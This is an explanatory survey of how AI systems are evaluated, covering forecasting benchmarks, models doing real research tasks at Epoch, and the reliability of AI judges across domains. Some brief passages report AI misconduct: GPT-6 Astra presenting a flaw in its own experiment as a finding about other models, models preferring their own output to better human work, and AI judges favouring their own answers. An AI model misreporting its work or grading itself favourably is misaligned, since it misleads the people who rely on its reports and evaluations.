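In forecasting, people and models can answer the same questions and be scored by the same rule. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks, drawn from nine sources that include prediction markets, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. The researchers gave 200 of the first questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The best models did about as well as the median public forecast and clearly worse than the superforecasters.

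Models had caught up with the best human forecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but an equal score doesn't show that a model has the same skill as a person. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that when questions come from prediction markets, a model may copy the market's probability. A copied forecast would be useful to someone who wants an election forecast, but it wouldn't help a hospital with a question that no market covers.

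Paleka and colleagues also show that a forecaster can top a leaderboard by gambling. Suppose every question in a test depends on the result of one evenly matched election. An honest forecaster answers 50 percent each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who bets everything on one party gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler comes first half the time. If many developers enter models, the winner may well be one whose extreme forecasts happened to be right. Winning this way is harder on ForecastBench, which covers many unrelated subjects. Still, Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that doing well on current forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

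### More capable models, worse forecasts

A model's rank can also depend on which part of forecasting the score measures. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared about 30 models' forecasting accuracy with their scores on Epoch's index. One set of questions was about a computer strategy game in which empires grow and sometimes collapse. Another used weekly measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine.

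For some questions, the models gave a single probability, such as the chance that an empire's treasury would grow, which the researchers scored with the Brier score. For others, the models gave a range of possible values, which the researchers scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS equals the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold, so a forecast gets a worse score the further its values are from the truth. The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, where a negative number means that more capable models did worse.

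| Questions | CRPS, shortest forecasts | CRPS, longest forecasts | Brier score, longest forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 0.67 | −0.42 | 0.45 |
| Measles | 0.64 | −0.41 | Roughly flat |

The two scores can rank models differently. For example, two models might forecast the number of measles cases 20 weeks ahead, which turns out to be 100. A cautious model gives an 80 percent chance of more than 50 cases and a 90 percent chance of fewer than 300. A more capable model detects exponential growth, so it gives a 95 percent chance of more than 50 cases but sets its 90 percent limit at 5,000. The capable model gets a better Brier score on whether there will be more than 50 cases, 0.0025 against 0.04. But it scores worse on the limit, because the usual penalty for setting a 90 percent limit too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 490 for the capable model and 20 for the cautious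 one.

Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated data. More capable models did worse (−0.62) when an epidemic grew exponentially until an intervention stopped it, but better (0.61) when growth was linear before a similar drop. More capable models raised their highest estimates to follow the growth and hardly changed their lowest ones, so they were badly wrong when growth stopped. Influenza, which rises less explosively than measles, did not show this reversal.

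Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. When the models knew the country and date of a Covid outbreak, the more capable ones did better again, but naming an episode of hyperinflation made no difference. The models identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Brazil's inflation might stabilise after a currency reform, but it still extended the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high. This resembles the fortress experiment, except that the model had already mentioned the relevant idea and still didn't use it.

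The reversal appeared only when growth was explosive and then broke off, so these results don't show that capable models are worse forecasters overall. Average CRPS also weights very large misses heavily, which suits a hospital buying beds better than one that only needs to know whether cases will rise. The tested models scored between 114 and 155 on Epoch's index, while the leaders in October 2026 scored 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Newer models may have overcome the problem, but within the tested range, greater capability made it worse.

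### Famous proofs and ordinary research

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The same month, Epoch AI reported that leading models could not do its staff's everyday research to the standard it expects of employees.

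Epoch AI published a first round of this study in October. Mantell and Stewart describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each had about as much background as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. This figure may overstate how close they were to doing the job, because the requirements they missed could be the hardest ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing.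 It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

The physicist made the same kind of mistake by treating an artifact of the measurement as a fact about the scan. GPT-6 Astra held Epoch's record in mathematics, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to explain its mistake.

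In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two were nearly tied on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards", which is hard to reconcile with these results, at least for this kind of research.

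Epoch is a single employer with its own standards, and 11 tasks are a small sample. But if leading models hardly differ in general capability, one would expect uneven performance like the 17-point difference between two models with nearly the same index score.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks. Hong and colleagues similarly found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

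Being able to check answers helps during training because reinforcement learning requires a signal of success. A computer can easily check a proof or run a program millions of times, while an expert may need hours to assess a research plan and months to try it out.

Checking also helps after training. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. Five hundred research plans may also include an excellent one, but somebody has to recognise it, and a model that prefers its own output to better work is badly suited to that task. Famous proofs therefore show what models can achieve with many attempts and a reliable check. In Epoch's study, models had one attempt and no such check.

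How easily answers can be checked doesn't fully explain which tasks AI models do well. A computer can instantly check who has won a video game, but Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won only 17 percent of its games at the hardest level of the card game *Slay the Spire*, compared with an estimated 85 percent for top human players. Developers may have put less effort into games than into mathematics, or long sequences of decisions may be inherently difficult.

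Models also appear to be getting better at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the success rate rose from 2.5 percent for the best system at the benchmark's release to 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase may come from the supporting software, which the researchers also upgraded. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done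 on a computer. He thinks its abilities are still uneven, but no longer because of simple errors.

These results show fast progress on open-ended tasks, but they don't show that the gap with mathematics is closing, because models have also advanced from school mathematics to famous conjectures. There is no common scale for comparing that advance with the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent of freelance projects. A buyer who wants open-ended work can be fairly confident that next year's model will do it better than this year's. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little help in deciding whether today's model does it well enough.

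## How the accuracy of AI judges varies between domains

Developers use AI judges because experts are slow and expensive. A model can grade two medical chatbots' answers to 5,000 questions overnight. Researchers have compared AI judges' grades with experts' verdicts in several fields, and the judges do well in some and badly in others. A model's own results in mathematics or law don't show how well it judges other models' work in those fields, because doing a task and grading it are different skills.

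### From prompt to verdict

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a special prompt. According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the prompt contains the original question, the answer to be scored, and either a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). If a chatbot has advised the hospital on the scan, the rubric might list two points for noticing that the survival figures start from different dates, one for asking whether fewer people died in a randomised trial, and one for mentioning the risk of unnecessary treatment. The judge scores the advice, for example three out of four, often with a short explanation. A program then extracts the score from the judge's text.

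In the other common method, comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Developers then rank models by how often their answers win. Nobody has to define a good answer in advance, but some judges tend to favour the answer in a particular position, such as the first. Developers can detect this position bias by showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

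A reference answer makes judging much easier. If the reference is 42 and the answer under review is 41, the judge needs no mathematical knowledge to mark the answer wrong. Without a reference, it needs knowledge of the subject or has to work out the answer itself.

To validate a judge, researchers run it on a sample of cases that already have trusted verdicts. These verdicts can come from an answer key in mathematics, but for medical advice they usually come from doctors who rate the same answers.

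### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the judge and the trusted verdict coincide. Suppose a doctor and an AI judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor passes | 75 | 5 |
| Doctor fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 85 answers, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement. The doctor passes 80 percent of the answers and the judge passes 85 percent. If the judge had picked its 85 at random, both would pass an answer 68 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.85) and both would fail it 3 percent of the time (0.20 × 0.15), so they would agree on 71 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judge gets from chance towards perfect agreement:

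kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here the kappa of 0.48 describes the judge better than the 85 percent agreement rate does, because the judge passed half of the 20 answers that the doctor failed.

Raw agreement is most misleading when nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers tested whether a judge could tell if responses described their own work faithfully, using 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The judge matched the researchers' labels 102 times, but it labelled every response faithful and so missed all three inaccurate ones, which gave it a kappa of 0. The 97 percent agreement therefore doesn't show that the judge can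 spot inaccuracy, although three inaccurate responses are too few to rule it out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the same problem in safety assessments, where judges kept giving the dominant label, such as "safe".

Kappa has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose the judge in the table is still just as good at spotting bad answers, but only 5 of the next 100 answers are bad. Its raw agreement rises to about 92 percent, while its kappa falls to 0.33. Kappas from different fields are therefore only roughly comparable.

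### What has changed since MT-Bench

The claim that AI judges match human raters goes back to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced a test called MT-Bench. Models answer 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and people compare the answers in pairs. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong AI judges in that study agreed with people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus more often than individual raters did.

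Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the test with 21 judges from nine providers. Raw agreement was still 79 to 85 percent, but the kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). That explains only part of the difference, since chance agreement of a third would turn 85 percent into a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human rater called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them, so rarely declaring a tie would lower a judge's kappa but not its raw agreement.

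Newer judges have hardly improved on MT-Bench, but they have improved greatly at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair already labelled. The table shows kappas for six of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

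| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 (7) | 0.61 (9) | 0.88 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |

GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.4 (2026) perform almost equally well on MT-Bench, but GPT-5.4's kappa is twice as high on JudgeBench. Earlier studies found that judges strongly preferred longer answers, but on MT-Bench none of the 21 judges had more than a negligible preference for them.

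Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is 0.89, while the correlation of MT-Bench with either is only about 0.50. Judges therefore ranked similarly on the two tests that have a designated right answer, but much less similarly on the one based on people's preferences. Restriction of range explains part of this difference, because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together that small chance differences can move a judge several places. But Llama 3.3's fall from fifth to near the bottom is too large to explain this way. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, Llama 3.3 changed 8 percent of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25 percent on JudgeBench, which suggests that it was often guessing on the harder questions. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 4 percent on MT-Bench and 2 percent on JudgeBench.

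These benchmarks differ in both subject and the kind of verdict the models must give, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered some scores.

Models trained specifically to judge also change rank between benchmarks. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) compared eight specialised judges and four general-purpose models on four benchmarks. Of these twelve, three specialised judges ranked highest on RewardBench, each with about 90.5 percent of verdicts correct. On JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50 percent, the same three scored between 63 and 66 percent, and a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, beat all three. Another specialised judge, ArmoRM-8B, fell from sixth place to last. These were mostly older models with at most 70 billion parameters.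 Qian and colleagues also tested a new judge of their own, which did best on all four benchmarks, but developers' tests of their own products call for some caution.

### From mathematics to everyday reasoning

In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested more directly whether judging skill carries over between subjects. They gave 16 small AI judges (at most 14 billion parameters each) a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning, such as choosing the most sensible continuation of a story or working out whom a pronoun refers to.

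The gap in judges' accuracy between mathematics and general reasoning ranged from under 10 percentage points to nearly 40, depending on the model family. The widest gap appeared when judges had to give their verdict within ten tokens (a few words). Under that limit, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 96 percent of the time in mathematics and 59 percent in general reasoning. The Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families had gaps of only about 10 points. The best judges scored 92 to 97 percent in mathematics, so a developer who tested judges only on mathematics would have found Qwen2.5-7B as good as any of them.

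Some of the gap arises because the judges had to give verdicts without reasoning first. When Laddha and colleagues let them reason, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the pronoun questions rose from 71 to 95 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy across all eight benchmarks rose from 77 to 87 percent. In mathematics, however, immediate verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways. A judge that has the reference answer often needs only to compare two numbers, and further reasoning can lead it to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

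These accuracy figures don't correct for chance. On one of the mathematics benchmarks, the two models that wrote the solutions got 95 and 82 percent of the questions right, so a judge that marked every solution correct would have scored about 89 percent. Laddha and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to law and medicine, where questions often have no short reference answer.

### Differences within medicine

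Medicine has some of the best evidence on recent judges. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers on clinical cases. They had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score answers with the same rubrics. The table shows how often two physicians agreed, and how often the best of the three judges agreed with the physicians.

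| Task | Physicians with each other | Best AI judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Real emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Difficult published diagnoses (NEJM) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions on managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

On three of the five tasks, the best judge for that task did as well as a physician. The best judges in the last column were chosen after the results were known, but a hospital has to choose its judge beforehand. No single judge matched the physicians on all five tasks. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68 percent of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 each agreed about 30 percent of the time.

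The judges weren't consistently strict or lenient either. Claude gave the published diagnoses an average score of 71 percent, compared with 88 percent from physicians, but it gave the emergency cases 82 percent, compared with the physicians' 78. Adding 17 points to all of Claude's scores would remove the gap on the published diagnoses but widen the gap on the emergency cases from 4 points to 21. A judge that has passed a check "in medicine" may therefore have passed it on only one kind of medical task, just as an auditor can be reliable on unpaid invoices but not on fraud.

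*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer judges. It recruited 149 American physicians to compare answers from four AI systems to 620 questions doctors had asked in practice, matching each question to a physician's specialty. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then judged the same pairs of answers. The judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. The average rank correlation with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.47 means the judge and the physicians put about 73 percent of the pairs of systems in the same order, and −0.20 means 40 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

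These correlations are rough because four systems give only six pairs to put in order. Physicians also rated two of the systems almost equally accurate, so a judge that reversed those two made no important mistake. The best-rated system was OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool whose maker had supplied the questions and emailed the surveys. The maker's involvement matters more for the ranking of the systems than for the comparison between judges and physicians. All three judges are older than the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models that now lead, and these newer models may do better.

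Other medical studies find fairly good agreement between AI judges and experts on average. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports raw agreement of 66 to 96 percent across 13 studies, with a median of 83 percent. For open-ended answers to Polish medical exams, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a kappa of 0.65 between medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The AI judges in that study relied too much on whether an answer used the same words as the reference, and often missed errors on points that the reference didn't cover.

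### Experts and lay raters

Much of the early evidence for AI judges came from general chat, where the raters needed no special knowledge. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared expert and lay raters. They wrote 25 requests for dietary advice and 25 about mental health, and had two OpenAI models answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten lay people chose the better dietary answers, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people chose the better mental health answers, and GPT-4 judged both sets.

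| Who agreed with whom on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Experts with GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Lay people with GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The four-point gap between dietetics and mental health means little with only 25 questions in each field. The judge agreed with lay people more often than with experts in both fields, and this gap is larger. A developer who validated the judge against lay raters would have reported 80 percent agreement, although it agreed with dietitians only 64 percent of the time.

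One reason is that lay people can't see some of the errors. If a chatbot explains clearly and confidently that the scan doubles survival, most readers will like the answer, while an epidemiologist will reject it. GPT-4 also missed errors that experts caught. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, and Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as the judge, often overlooked problems like this. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts worried that the detail would overwhelm a client.

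Another reason, Szymanski and colleagues suggest, is that developers train models mainly on lay people's preferences. In that case, a judge's agreement with lay raters partly reflects what it learned from people like them. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert made it agree slightly more with experts and less with lay people, but this didn't work reliably. Its agreement with psychologists about which mental health answer was clearer fell from 70 to 40 percent. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current judges. But however good the judge is, lay raters will still miss errors they don't know enough to recognise.

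### How disagreement among experts limits the score

An AI judge can't agree perfectly with experts who disagree with each other. Suppose every comparison has a right verdict, and each expert finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a² + (1 − a)²

The dietitians agreed with each other 75 percent of the time, which implies that a typical dietitian was right about 85 percent of the time (a ≈ 0.85). Even a perfect judge would then agree with a typical dietitian only 85 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge that agreed with them 68 percent of the time would be right about 75 percent of the time. Like Spearman's correction for noisy tests, this calculation estimates how often the judge would agree with the experts if they made no errors. It fails if the experts disagree because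 they legitimately want different things from an answer, since there is then no single right verdict.

The calculation also shows why a judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being better than all of them. Any judge more accurate than the typical expert will do this. Comparing the judge with an average of several experts makes it even easier, because averaging removes some of their individual errors. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to distressed people on qualities such as how much they soothed the person. The kappas between the experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 depending on the quality, while two AI judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average. The researchers warn against concluding that the judges outperformed the experts.

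Results also depend on how researchers combine several experts' opinions into one standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but with the majority in only 51 percent. Matching at least one expert is a very easy test, because either verdict passes when experts split on a yes-or-no question.

A judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well human experts agree with each other. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) reports both figures for two datasets. On general comparisons of answers, the best judge's kappa was 0.75, well below the human raters' 0.92. On technical support questions, the best judge's kappa was lower, at 0.62, but it did at least as well as the human raters, who reached 0.56.

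By this standard, AI judges have done well in several fields. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) checked a small model, GPT-5-nano, on questions about engineering and cookery. The model agreed with human raters 62 to 80 percent of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 69 to 77 percent of the time. With 60 questions per field, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the study could have missed a moderate shortfall. On questions about how groups of people think and behave, *GroupToM-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between GPT-5's scores and experts' scores on 100 responses, although scores can correlate well even if one rater is consistently more generous.

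Sometimes experts agree with each other so little that comparing an AI judge with them is nearly useless. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians comparing the same two answers agreed about 75 percent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.23 to 0.38 on most qualities and 0.09 on which answer was easier to verify. Discussion or clearer instructions can help. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) recounts that experts rating summaries of news articles had a kappa of 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in a second. Crowd workers had a kappa of 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round.

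### When judges agree with each other

Because experts are expensive, researchers sometimes check AI judges against each other. *Magis-Bench* (2026) did this for magistrate-level legal tasks. Four AI judges ranked the models that attempted them almost identically, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers take this as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality.

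They may be right, but ranking models is easier than grading individual answers. Errors on single answers partly cancel out over many tasks. If some models are much better than others, any sensible judge will also put them in roughly the right order. The same four judges might still often disagree about whether a particular ruling was sound.

AI judges can also share a mistake. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared verdicts on AI-written reviews of scientific literature. Human experts agreed with each other 86 percent of the time on which review was more useful overall. Two AI judges from different developers agreed with each other more than 70 percent of the time on every quality they assessed, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. The researchers suspect that both judges favored fluent writing and tidy formatting, and gave too little weight to whether the cited papers supported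 the claims.

When judges make the same errors, adding more of them helps little. Yang and colleagues had one small model judge each case five times and took the majority verdict, which raised its accuracy on a difficult set of comparisons only from 46 to 48 percent. Feng and colleagues pooled their three medical judges, and the combined ranking was almost uncorrelated with the physicians' (−0.07). The near-perfect agreement on the legal tasks could therefore mean that all four judges recognise good legal reasoning, or that they all favour the same style of writing. Researchers would have to compare the judges' verdicts with those of lawyers to find out which.

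## Whether validation in one domain can certify an AI judge for another

A developer who has validated an AI judge on mathematics may want to use it on law without paying lawyers to validate it again. The mathematics results apply to law only if the judge's error rates are the same in both fields, and testing on mathematics cannot show that they are.

### What has to stay the same

Suppose the judge passes or fails each answer. Two numbers describe its mistakes: its sensitivity, which is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers it fails. A developer who knows both can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true share of good answers:

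true share = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose the judge passes 60 percent of a chatbot's answers. If it passes 90 percent of good answers and fails 90 percent of bad ones, as it did in mathematics, the true share of good answers is (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 62.5 percent. If it fails only 60 percent of bad answers in law, the true share is (0.6 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 40 percent. With 800 answers in each domain, the counts are:

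| | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 500 | 320 |
| Good answers that pass | 450 | 288 |
| Bad answers that pass | 30 | 192 |
| All answers that pass | 480 | 480 |

The pass rate is the same in both domains, so the developer can't tell from it that most of the legal answers are bad. About 6 percent of passing answers are bad in mathematics, compared with 40 percent in law.

The formula can correct the pass rate in law only if the developer knows the judge's error rates in law. Researchers who reuse error rates from elsewhere have to assume that those rates stay the same. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity and specificity from 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews, used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and listed this assumption as a limitation. The assumption is fairly safe when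 all the pairs are of the same kind, but much less safe between mathematics and law. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when a judge can barely tell good answers from bad. If specificity fell to 20 percent, the formula's denominator would be 0.1, and a one-point change in the pass rate would move the estimate by ten points.

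A judge that has a high rate of agreement with experts can still produce an inaccurate pass rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge agreeing with the truth 85 percent of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 15 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 30 points apart. In one of their tests, Llama 3 70B, which answered 79 percent of exam questions correctly, got the ranking of the ten leading models of the time badly wrong.

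### Why the error rates change

In a new domain, a judge may have to grade questions it can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, analysts with finance degrees marked the answers, and five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the analysts when it picked the more correct of two answers.

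| Reference answer the judge received | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

With its own answers as references, GPT-4o had an overall kappa of 0.64, but it did badly on the questions it couldn't answer. A correct reference raised its kappa on those questions to 0.80, so they could be graded. Newer models could answer many of these questions, but developers will also ask them to grade harder ones. A judge that can solve nearly every mathematics problem in a test but only half of the legal ones will probably be less accurate in law, even if nothing else differs between the fields.

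A judge can also do well in one domain by relying on surface features that happen to accompany quality there. Suppose long answers in mathematics are usually better because they show every step, while long answers in law are often padded. A judge that rewards length would pass validation in mathematics but fail in law. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple models that used only the surface form of answers could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets, including 67 percent of people's votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore score moderately well on such a test without understanding the answers.

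Chen and colleagues propose two conditions for a valid judge. It should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality of an answer unchanged, and change its verdict when a small edit changes the quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first condition scored only 0.319 on the second. In the hospital's case, such a judge would rightly ignore a change in formatting but might also ignore an edit that made two survival figures start from different dates.

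A judge's errors also depend on whose answers it grades. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge tested on a set of medical questions ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 percent of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. The judges favoured their own answers even when they didn't know who had written them, and favoured answers from other models in their family by about as much. The comparison with outside judges matters because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with trusted judgments of the same answers.

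This self-preference probably has more than one cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, so a judge had no writing style to favour. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. So a familiar style may explain some of the bias in blind tests of written answers.

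Shared mistakes are another likely cause. If a judge would itself give a wrong answer, it will mark other models correct for giving the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this on multiple-choice questions. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A developer who validates a judge on one company's answers in mathematics therefore can't assume that it will be equally fair to another company's answers in law.

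Some domains have no agreed answers for measuring error rates. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 14 questions about tendencies in legal philosophy. On the five questions where people agreed with each other most (76 to 81 percent), models agreed with people 75 to 79 percent of the time. On the two where people agreed least (51 and 53 percent), models agreed with people 48 and 54 percent of the time. Because people agreed with each other about as rarely, the low figures don't show whether the models reasoned well or badly. A judge's record in mathematics shows how well it finds the correct answer, but questions in such a domain may not have one.

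### Direct tests of transfer

Researchers have begun to test directly whether findings about a judge in one domain hold in another. Afrin and Shihab did this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026) for judges that state the probability that an answer is correct. Such judges are often badly calibrated, but developers can recalibrate them using some labelled answers. One method, temperature scaling, uses a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. For an overconfident judge, it might turn 99 percent into 91 percent and 90 percent into 75 percent. Another method, Platt scaling, can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

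Afrin and Shihab fitted these corrections in one domain and applied them in another. They tested 1,176 transfers using 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and general knowledge. The table covers the 448 main transfers, which used eight small judges. Before correction, these judges had an average Brier score of 0.414 (lower is better).

| Method | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where the score got worse |
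|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

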